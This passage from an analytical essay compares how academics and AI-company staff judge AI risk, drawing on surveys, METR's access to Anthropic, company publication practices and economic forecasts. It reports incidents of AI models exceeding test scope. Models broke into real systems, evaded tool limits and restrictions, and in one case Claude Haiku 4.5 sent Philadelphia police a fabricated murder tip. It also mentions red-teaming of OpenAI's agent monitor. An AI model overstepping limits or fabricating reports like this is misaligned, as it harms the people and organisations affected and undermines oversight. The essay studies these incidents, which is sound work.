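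*Resource Democratization* reports that more than 500 AI researchers surveyed were more concerned about a lack of talent and data than about compute, and that academics differed little from company researchers. But CSET, a Georgetown University think tank whose report appears to cover the same survey, found that academics were more likely than company researchers to say their compute needs were growing faster than their access. Among researchers who had revised a project, over three quarters gave trouble getting enough compute as the reason, according to *The AI innovation race*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

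These answers are compatible if people plan their work around the chips they have. A professor who never considers training a large model will not report a lack of chips as an obstacle. A few chips may also be enough for most of what academics want to find out.

Academics can do influential work with modest hardware. In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) collected 13,921 NLP papers published between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2025 papers that reported how many GPUs they used, only 11.7 percent used nine or more. Each year from 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most computing capability accounted for 84 to 90 percent of the reported total, but only 27 to 32 percent of the citations. Fewer than half of the papers gave enough detail for this comparison, and Chen and colleagues could not tell how long the chips had run.

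### Which risks each side studies

The fullest comparison of what companies and universities publish about risk is *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025). It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford and Washington). Strauss and colleagues used keywords and then an OpenAI model to identify 1,178 papers about safety and reliability, which the model sorted into eight categories. When a paper had authors from several institutions, they split the credit among those institutions.

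Safety and reliability made up 16 percent of the companies' papers and 12 percent of the universities'. The companies' safety research concentrated on alignment and on testing models, usually before release, while most of the influential research on ethics and bias came from universities. Across all the generative AI papers, those from companies averaged 78 citations and those from universities 22.

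Strauss and colleagues then searched for words linked to problems that arise once people are using a model. With credit split between the two groups, the universities had published 3,578 papers and the companies 1,527, so the last two columns of the table adjust for the number of papers each group published.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Per 1,000 university papers | Per 1,000 company papers |
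|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Universities studied medicine and misinformation far more than companies did. Companies gave more attention to accuracy, where customers notice failures. Neither group studied the last four subjects much. Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies "severely neglect" the risks of AI in use, and blame commercial incentives and a philosophy focused on existential risk. But these subjects took up only 6 percent of the universities' papers and 4 percent of the companies', which supports a milder conclusion.

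Keywords are a crude guide to what a paper is about. Only 26 percent of the medical papers counted as safety research, so many of the others may describe useful hospital applications of AI. Some company papers on flattery were categorized as alignment research. The collection undercounts Meta's research and lacks the full record of an OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations. Companies also choose what to publish, and Google DeepMind may be holding back research for competitive reasons. The study's funders included the Omidyar Network, one of the foundations behind Humanity AI, which funds work on present harms.

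The comparison is even weaker evidence about compute. Strauss and colleagues did not record how much compute each project used, and all six universities are prominent research institutions, so the study provides little evidence about academics at poorer ones. Academics might study bias because the work needs few chips, because journals reward criticism of AI, or because they think bias matters. A person's research topic also doesn't cover everything they worry about, since someone who studies bad medical advice may also fear extinction.

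### From distance to doubt

Some researchers leave universities altogether. New AI PhDs were equally likely to choose academia or industry in 2011, according to Klyman and colleagues. Industry's share in the United States and Canada peaked at 77 percent in 2022 but fell to 63 percent by 2024, according to Wally Boston's *AI in Academia*. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* reports that the number of new AI PhDs grew by 22 percent over those two years, with all the growth going to academia.

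Compute is probably a minor reason for leaving academia. Most academics in CSET's survey did not name it as a major factor that could make them move. Pay differs widely, with Klyman and colleagues putting the average at $113,000 for an American computer science professor and $335,000 for an AI research scientist at a company such as Meta. Whatever their reasons, if the people who leave expect the most from large models, the academics who remain will be more sceptical on average even if nobody changes their mind. This is plausible, but these figures don't show whether it has happened.

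Those who stay have to take many company results on trust. Besiroglu and colleagues examined 94 NeurIPS conference papers that presented new models. Purely academic teams released their code about 81 percent of the time, and the fitted trend implies about 49 percent for purely company teams. The sample is small, but the difference is unlikely to be chance. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts an asterisk beside every reference that a for-profit AI company published or that mostly company-affiliated authors wrote, so readers can allow for the source without dismissing the result.

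Most people Gururaja and colleagues interviewed doubted that experiments on closed models were scientifically sound. One company researcher was less concerned and compared large models to the Large Hadron Collider, which few could build but a whole field relies on. But the collider is a public project, while the owner of a closed model decides what outsiders can examine. Academics also lack access to unreleased models and to data on how people use models.

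An academic who lacks compute may doubt that a company's models are as powerful as it claims, and so worry less about catastrophe. Or they may accept the claim but suspect the company's motives, and worry more about its power over everyone else.

The evidence that academics are suspicious of AI companies is better than the evidence that they doubt AI's capabilities. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed 327 active NLP researchers in mid-2022 for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). Eighty-two percent of the academics thought private firms had too much influence over the field, compared with 58 percent of those in industry. Pew's later survey found a similar gap in trust. But academics can resent companies' influence for reasons unrelated to compute, and people who already distrust companies are less likely to work for them.

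Only 17 percent of Michael and colleagues' respondents, who included company researchers, thought that scaling up existing methods would solve practically any important problem in their field. That is a very strong claim, and they were responding months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the interviews by Field, Douglas and Krueger in 2025, academics were less convinced than frontier staff that AI would soon do research by itself. This could be because academics have less contact with the models, or because they have a more realistic view of how hard research is.

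### Concern without large computers

Much research on AI risk doesn't require training a model. Hoes and Gilardi needed only news headlines and participants, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues used only mathematics. A researcher can test a model's medical advice for racial bias by asking the model thousands of questions, which costs far less than building it.

Academics can also study open-weight models close to the frontier. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on general benchmarks. Epoch AI estimated in October that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months. An academic who doubts a company's report of a dangerous ability may therefore be able to look for it in an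 open-weight model within a year.

Running such a model is still difficult for someone with four chips. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 1,000 gigabytes of memory. An H100 chip typically has 80 gigabytes, so running the model requires at least 13 chips. Renting 16 at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $5,400 a week. A modest research grant could cover that, but many academics have no cloud budget.

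Researchers' concern about AI does not always match their access to compute. Bengio, who is alarmed, is a professor at the University of Montreal. In Michael and colleagues' survey, where 73 percent of respondents worked in academia, 36 percent of those who took a side thought AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. LeCun, who does not fear extinction, was at Meta when it announced its 350,000 H100s.

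The compute divide that matters most for frontier AI is between a few developers and everyone else, including most of the industry. The AI Impacts survey did not compare those groups, so its matching medians for academic and company researchers do not rule out compute as a cause of differences in concern. Most company researchers are not well equipped either. Hao and colleagues found no significant difference between the number of GPUs that academic and company teams reported, although companies dominated the most powerful set-ups. Besiroglu and colleagues did find a gap at NeurIPS in 2021, where teams with company authors reported hardware five times as powerful as other teams'. But five times the power of four chips is equivalent to only 20 chips, while xAI has used a cluster of 100,000.

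### What public compute could change

Governments have tried to narrow the divide by providing computers for researchers. The table shows how long various machines would take to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's if they ran nothing else and each chip achieved the speed assumed above.

| Computer | Chips | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| A typical academic's GPUs | 4 | 10,000 years |
| Princeton's cluster | 300 | 130 years |
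| Isambard-AI, United Kingdom | 5,448 | 7 years |
| National Supercomputing Centre, Switzerland | 10,000 | 4 years |
| JUPITER, European Union | about 24,000 | 20 months |
| xAI's cluster in 2024 | 100,000 | 5 months |

Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, opened in 2025 as part of Britain's AI Research Resource. JUPITER, in the German town of Jülich, opened the same year with money from Germany and the European Union. Both machines serve many projects at once, so no single team could use all of either one for long. In 2025 the European Commission also proposed "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. Each would match xAI's 2024 cluster in chip count but serve companies as well as academics.

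The United States has given less help to each of a larger number of researchers. Its National AI Research Resource began as a pilot that supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years, according to Allen and Taufer. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version. If the centre spent all of that on renting chips at $2 an hour each, it could pay for about 5 percent of one training run the size of Grok 4's.

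Public computers can also mostly benefit the universities that need them least. Between 2014 and 2023, researchers at America's most research-intensive universities accounted for about 71 percent of the users of the country's shared national computers and roughly three-quarters of the computing time. Researchers at other universities often have heavier teaching loads and less help with applications. Large clusters also need specialist engineers, whom few academic groups employ. Some researchers in CSET's survey were sceptical about government-provided resources, and most said grants would be useful to them.

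Repeating a frontier training run would be a poor use of public money anyway. Besiroglu and colleagues recommend that governments direct public compute to work that companies are likely to neglect, such as independent scrutiny of large models and research on their safety. They think academics suit this work because academics can publish embarrassing results without harming a product of their own. As an example of the pressure on company staff, they cite reports that Google dismissed an employee who had co-written a paper on the dangers of large language models. Isambard-AI is big enough for this kind of research. It could give 340 projects 16 chips each at the same time, enough for every team to run a trillion-parameter open-weight model.

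Access to a public computer could change the minds of academics who doubt what large models can do because they have never worked closely with one. It could also confirm their doubts, if the models turned out to be less capable than companies say. Suspicion of the companies would probably last longer, since academics couldn't use a public computer to learn about a company's motives or its unreleased models.

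Governments could test whether lack of compute changes what academics believe by allocating computing time by lottery whenever a programme has more qualified applicants than it can supply. Researchers would survey every applicant about AI's abilities and risks before the lottery and again a year later. If winners and losers still gave similar answers, lack of compute would be a poor explanation for what academics believe.

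## What companies can see that outsiders cannot

To inspect a frontier model, outsiders mostly need the developer's permission rather than the enormous amount of compute it takes to build one. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, had staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They did the work of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Many university departments could spare that much labour, but even a professor with access to a public supercomputer could not read the internal records that Anthropic showed METR.

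### What insiders hold

Staff use new models before anyone else. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. During those seven months, an OpenAI researcher and a professor might have disagreed about what language models could do simply because they had used different ones. Early use can raise concern, because staff see new abilities first. It can also lower concern, because people who work with a model all day learn how often it fails at ordinary tasks.

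Insiders also know what made a new model better than the last one. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the speed-up. If that is right, recursive self-improvement may have begun, which is alarming. If the speed-up instead came mainly from extra chips and staff, it would last only as long as the company could keep paying for them.

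Outsiders can compare the scores of released models, but METR could also examine Anthropic's figures for training compute, headcount and use of AI. Even with those figures, its estimate of how much progress had sped up depended on the method. Scores on Anthropic's index of many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but only 1.4 times as fast when METR included other developers' models.

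Companies keep transcripts of what a model wrote and did during a task, so they can count the times when nothing went wrong. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet. It found three break-ins across six runs, or about one run in 23,500. An outsider who heard only about the break-ins could not have known that they were rare.

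A different test gave a far more worrying rate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs (21 percent), the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The two rates come from different models and set-ups, so neither is the true rate of misbehaviour. Staff who look mostly at the first rate will probably worry less than staff who look mostly at the second.

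Companies have records of what their customers do. These might show people planning fraud or becoming dependent on a chatbot, or they might show that nearly all use is mundane. Outsiders hear mainly about cases that reach a newspaper or a court, which are worse than average. But they also miss harms that no victim notices, so it is hard to say whether seeing the records would make them more or less concerned. The shortage of such data may help explain why universities publish so little about deployed AI systems.

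### The false tip in Philadelphia

In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026), Anthropic described four kinds of unintended action by Claude. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal and considered these actions much less serious than the earlier break-ins.

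On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 used a form on a Philadelphia police site to send a false tip about an unsolved murder. It had been inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic had told it never to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of the killer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

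The police knew nothing about the false tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam (Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). They criticised the company for taking two months to report it (The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police*, 2026) and called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

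Haiku 4.5 had been on sale since October 2025, so anyone could have tested it. Outsiders lacked only the record of what it had done on that website.

A company can also hold records for months without reading them. In August 2026 Anthropic discovered that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. Its July search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff noticed only while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. The review found no other cases as serious as the four break-ins already known.

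Nobody had found the January break-in by the spring, so it cannot explain any concern that people at Anthropic felt then. This limits how much of the difference in concern private information can explain. The break-in came to light during preparations for METR's visit, which shows that insiders can also learn from outside scrutiny.

Insiders can still misinterpret the records they read. In July Anthropic described the first three break-ins as closer to operational failures, because a misconfigured test had given Claude internet access and Claude kept writing that its targets were simulated. Researchers later reran the Mythos 5 incident from various points with edited evidence. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did not meaningfully change the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In September Anthropic concluded that the model had shown biased reasoning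 and recklessness, and that the company had inferred too much from Claude's own statements.

The July account suited people who, like LeCun, blame badly built test environments. The September account gives more support to those who fear the models themselves, although Anthropic still thinks the break-ins would not have happened if the tests had been properly cut off from the internet. Outsiders could not correct the July account when it appeared. They can now check part of the September account because Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript.

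### The certainty trough

People who know a technology well can trust it less than people who only use it. In *Inventing Accuracy*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1990) studied nuclear missile guidance systems and the people who argued about their accuracy. Those who produced the accuracy figures knew how much guesswork had gone into them. People who were committed to the missiles but only used the figures had the fewest doubts, while those who felt alienated from the missile programme or preferred a rival weapon had the most.

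Doubt about a technology is lowest among people at a middle distance from the work, so plotting doubt against distance produces the dip that MacKenzie called the certainty trough. *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) calls it an oversimplification to expect that those closest to a technology have the most confidence in it and that the ignorant fear it.

Parts of the AI dispute seem to fit this pattern. Hubinger and Pachocki, who help produce the evidence on whether models are safe, stress how poor it is. Investors and business customers usually see only benchmark scores and working products, so they would be in the trough. Critics such as Marx, who reject the companies' whole project, would be on the far side. The pattern also fits Pew's finding that university experts trust AI companies less than company experts do.

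Field's small survey fits the trough less well. Industry researchers were far less worried than safety researchers, as the trough would predict if most industry researchers use frontier models rather than study their safety. But the academics, who should have been the most doubtful, were much closer to the industry researchers than to the safety researchers.

The theory has a problem, because doubting that AI is as powerful as companies say is different from doubting that anyone can control it. A critic who disbelieves everything a company says will often conclude that its models are too weak to kill everyone. Seymour, for example, deeply distrusts the companies but does not fear scheming machines. The trough therefore explains who believes company claims better than it explains who fears catastrophe.

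If concern depends on seeing the evidence firsthand, a person's employer is only a rough guide to how concerned they will be. A salesperson at OpenAI may know less about how its models misbehave than a professor who spends her days testing them. Some of the sharpest disagreements should therefore be inside the companies, between those who test the models and those who sell them. Safety staff do speak more bluntly than their employers, but many of them were worried before they took the job, so what they have seen there may not be the reason.

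### What companies choose to publish

Outsiders depend on what companies release, and press reports about two companies suggest that commercial interests affect what that includes. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish, including through a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Some current and former staff described a reluctance to release results that would help rivals or make Google's Gemini models look bad. In December 2025 Wired reported that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left as the company grew more guarded about research on AI's economic harms. OpenAI replied that it had widened the scope of its economic research.

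Both stories relied heavily on unnamed sources. If they are accurate, the published record makes AI look less harmful to workers than the companies' own research does, and outsiders who rely on it would worry too little about jobs. Limits on papers about new methods instead hide how fast a company is advancing, which matters more to people who fear loss of control.

A company can also publish a finding in a more reassuring form than the one it uses internally. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a confidential version put the central estimate of the speedup slightly under a factor of two. In that version, the company said this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that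 one of the main indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement, though not false, left out most of the uncertainty.

Critics object that companies grade their own work, and METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report gives them some support. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that the risk from AI automating its research was low. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. One problem was that Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used its models, which METR thought had too few respondents and questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. METR still accepted that the risk was low, partly because it had seen non-public evidence, including Anthropic's internal tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration.

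When a company tests its own model, it can also make the model look weaker than it is. A model's score depends on the tools, instructions and number of attempts that the tester allows. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* gives an example from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On part of it, Anthropic reported 0.21 for its model Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for the newer Sonnet 3.7, but METR had already obtained 0.51 with Sonnet 3.6. The gap between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the gap Anthropic reported between the two models. Anthropic need not have wanted a low score, as it may have had less time or used a poorer set-up, but a reader of its results would have badly underestimated Sonnet 3.6.

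Some test results are hard for outsiders to interpret. Epoch AI reviewed how companies test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. It found that automatically graded questions made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's tests, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. Readers can usually look up sample questions for these. For the remaining tests, the companies gave too little information to tell what a score meant.

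### Reasons for secrecy

Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it holds back some details because they could help malicious actors, and others, such as facts about compute and training, because they are commercially sensitive. It did not name the organisations in its October incident report because they had asked it not to, and because naming them might expose weaknesses in their systems. Customers' right to privacy is also a good reason not to publish their conversations.

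The commercial reason is the hardest to assess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative about the speed of Anthropic's research. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could "accelerate other AI developers". Anyone who thinks the race is dangerous should want that information kept from rivals. The information is also worth a great deal of money to Anthropic, so the company would want to keep it secret even if the race were harmless.

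Anthropic showed the redacted passages of its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview to technical employees and some external reviewers, and asked them to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. This helps only readers who trust the reviewers.

The British Parliament, like the public, could not obtain the full report. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and trade, wrote to Anthropic about METR's assessment. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to provide either the unredacted report or the missing information. White (2026) accepted in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR’s work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

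### Forms of access

Outsiders can learn about a frontier model in several ways, and the ones that reveal most depend most on the company's consent.

| Form of access | What an outsider can verify | Who has it in 2026 | Cost to independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How a released model answers and acts | Almost anyone who can pay | Very little |
| Research programmes | The same, with more use of the model | Researchers whom the company approves | Some, because the company chooses them |
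| Released usage data | Broad patterns of use, in the company's own categories | Anyone | Little, but the company selects the data |
| Outside evaluators | What a model can do, or whether a company's report supports its conclusions | AISI, METR, SecureBio and a few others | They need the company's cooperation |
| Evaluators inside the company | Internal models, records and what staff say about them | METR at Anthropic | The company can redact findings and end the access |
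| Legal duties to disclose | Whether the company reported what the law covers | Regulators, and the public in part | Little |

AISI shows what an outside evaluator can do. It published its findings about Mythos 5 on 4 August, more than eleven weeks before Anthropic's assessment of the incident. As a government body, it does not need Anthropic's money, but it needs access to the company's models.

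METR's access has varied by company and month. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let it examine internal models and non-public information. In October, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported on a three-week attempt to defeat the system OpenAI uses to catch misbehaving agents inside the company. METR says they found several new weaknesses.

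The terms of METR's access to Anthropic changed within a few months. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't, and it redacted nothing. For the later study of research speed, six METR employees had company equipment, desks in Anthropic's offices and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers about any redactions and whether the missing material mattered. METR saw far more in the later study, but readers could check less of its reasoning than in the earlier review.

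METR's independence is disputed. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not independent enough, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that the research centre it works from also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would have to withdraw under the rules for accountants, who may not audit people they have lived with or dated.

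Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for its work in the autumn but could use Anthropic's models for free, which it did mostly for data analysis. Anthropic gave METR much deeper access in August despite METR's harsh review in May, so criticism has not yet ended the relationship. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because METR would have no remedy if Anthropic changed its mind.

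Laws could require companies to disclose what they see, but existing duties cover few of the relevant records. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state. The law defines such incidents mainly by death, injury or an increased risk of catastrophe, so a false tip in a spam folder would probably not count. The state also keeps individual reports confidential. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators, is only a pledge.

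METR's conclusions give some idea of how wider access might change opinion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR was therefore a little more worried than Anthropic and much less worried than Hubinger. It said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

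Academics who saw the same evidence might therefore still disagree. But METR exists to study dangerous AI, and its staff presumably took the danger seriously before they joined. Anthropic could learn more about how persuasive its private evidence is by giving the same access to a few researchers who doubt that AI could ever threaten humanity.

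## What the disagreement turns on and what evidence would change minds

Two people who read the same company records can still disagree about how dangerous AI is. They may expect AI to improve at different rates, or they may disagree about what very capable AI would do to the world. A few more years of test results could settle the disagreement about the rate of improvement but would do little to resolve the one about AI's effects.

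### What economists and AI experts forecast

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two kinds of disagreement in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public. The company employees were researchers and engineers at organisations that build or apply frontier models, so they resemble frontier developers' staff more closely than the "industry" groups in earlier surveys do. But only 27 took part, alongside 69 economists and 25 policy researchers. The survey took about eight hours, and only 3 percent of the experts invited finished it.

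Participants estimated the chances of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of those that would take five days. In the rapid scenario, it outperforms every freelance programmer and does years of research in months or days. Participants then forecast growth, employment and inequality, both overall and under each scenario.

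On average, the economists gave slow progress a 39 percent chance, moderate progress 47 percent and rapid progress 14 percent. Karger and colleagues combined the company employees and policy researchers into one group of "AI experts", who also considered rapid progress least likely. The two groups' forecasts differed mainly in the long run, and most in the case of rapid progress.

| Median forecast for the United States | Economists | AI experts |
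|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth, 2025–2029, overall | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Yearly growth, 2025–2029, if progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| Yearly growth, 2045–2049, overall | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Yearly growth, 2045–2049, if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Unemployment in 2050, if progress is rapid | 6% | 8% |
| Workers' share of output in 2050, if progress is rapid | 45% | 40% |

An economy that grows by 3.5 percent a year doubles in 20 years, and one that grows by 5.3 percent nearly triples. Neither group expected growth near the 30 percent that some writers have discussed. The economists most often attributed their caution to how slowly businesses adopted electricity, cars and personal computers. Still, Karger and colleagues found far more disagreement within each group than between the groups.

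### Splitting up the disagreement

Karger and colleagues split the variance of the economists' forecasts into four parts to find out what the economists disagreed about. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and it measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Two of the parts come from each forecaster's own uncertainty about the speed of progress and about its consequences. The other two come from disagreement between forecasters about the same two things.

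Here is an example with two invented forecasters, Ana and Ben, who count equally. "Slower" covers both slow and moderate progress.

| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if progress is slower | Growth if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% | 2% | 3% |
| Ben | 40% | 2% | 6% |

Suppose each of them is also unsure of every growth figure, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so uncertainty about consequences contributes 1.00.

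Their average chance of rapid progress is 30 percent. Ben gives it twice the chance that Ana does, so his forecast gets two-thirds of the weight in the rapid scenario. Average growth there is

(1/3 × 3) + (2/3 × 6) = 5 percent

Their disagreement about consequences in the rapid scenario is the variance around that average, which is 1/3 × (3 − 5)² + 2/3 × (6 − 5)² = 2. The scenario has a 30 percent chance, so this disagreement contributes 0.3 × 2 = 0.60. They agree about growth if progress is slower, so that scenario adds nothing.

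Speed matters because average growth is 3 points higher in the rapid scenario than in the slower one. If someone gives rapid progress a chance p, not knowing which scenario will occur adds p × (1 − p) × 3² to the variance of their forecast. That is 1.44 for Ana and 2.16 for Ben, or 1.80 on average. Ana and Ben are each 10 points from their average chance of 30 percent, so their disagreement about speed adds 0.1² × 3² = 0.09 to the variance.

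The table compares the example, whose total variance is 3.49, with two of the economists' real forecasts. The participation rate is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

| Source of variance | Ana and Ben | Economists: growth to 2030 | Economists: participation rate in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about consequences | 1.00 | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about consequences | 0.60 | 16.1% | 39.7% |
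| Each person's uncertainty about speed | 1.80 | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about speed | 0.09 | 0.3% | 0.2% |

In the growth forecasts, the economists' disagreement about AI's consequences was about 50 times as large as their disagreement about the speed of AI progress. The ratio was even larger for participation. This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham, who argued in 2025 that forecasters mostly agree on the economics and disagree about AI itself. Most of the variance, however, came from economists being very unsure of their own forecasts, rather than from disagreement between them.

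The result depends on who took part. Half of the economists gave rapid progress a chance between 7 and 20 percent, so they disagreed little about it. If Ana were certain that progress would be slower and Ben were certain that it would be rapid, the same method would attribute all of their disagreement to speed. A debate between Amodei and a typical economist might be closer to Ana and Ben's.

The categories are also broad. Two people who both expect "rapid" progress may imagine very different machines, and the method then counts their disagreement about AI as one about economics. Karger and colleagues accept this but think the effect is small, because participants' written explanations described similar technology. They also had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios, although the economists disagreed substantially about which was more likely. The merger probably changes little, since the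 economists' median growth forecasts for the two scenarios differed by only 0.6 points.

### Anthropic's staff and the American public

A survey by Anthropic seems to point the other way. For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic staff and a sample of American adults mostly the same questions in August 2026. Ninety-one percent of staff and 39 percent of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of staff and 5 percent of American workers thought AI would be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then.

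Among both staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was very similar in strength. PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the survey, adds that both groups had similar views of what AI can already do. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the two groups have had different experiences of AI but don't seem to hold different theories of the labour market.

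Those experiences are very different. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Among people who use AI at work, 59 percent of Anthropic's staff and 26 percent of the public said that it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less.

This survey is weak evidence about academics because Anthropic compared its staff only with the general public. An economics professor may agree with the public about what AI can do but have a different theory of employment. Anthropic also studied its own workforce. The 1,334 employees who answered were about a quarter of the 5,300 it had by November, and those most excited about AI may have been the most likely to reply. The public sample was 10,980 people.

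Sacher and colleagues also fed each person's answers into an economic model. Zhou (2026) reports in *How AI Is Reshaping Work* that the answers implied growth of 17.1 percent in 2030 for the median employee and 5.4 percent for the median member of the public. At 17.1 percent, the economy would double in about four and a half years. According to PyTorchKR, beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to the gap. Those beliefs concern how useful AI is in practice as well as how clever it is, so they do not fit neatly under either speed or consequences.

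The 5.4 percent figure depends heavily on the model. When Karger and colleagues asked the public directly, the median forecast for average growth to 2030 was 2.4 percent. AI experts expected only 3.7 percent even if progress was rapid. These were different people, and most answered many months earlier, but the gap is too large to ignore. People who believe that AI will do much of their work may also believe that regulation, slow adoption or politics will keep the economy from growing as fast as the model predicts.

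### From growth to catastrophe

Karger and colleagues measured disagreement about the economy, but no one seems to have done the same for catastrophe. A rough calculation is possible using median estimates from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 percent after slow progress and 10 percent after rapid progress.

Suppose two people accept both figures and, to keep things simple, ignore moderate progress. One gives rapid progress a 14 percent chance, like the average economist, and the other gives it 90 percent. Their estimates of the risk would be

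(0.14 × 10) + (0.86 × 2) ≈ 3 percent

(0.90 × 10) + (0.10 × 2) ≈ 9 percent

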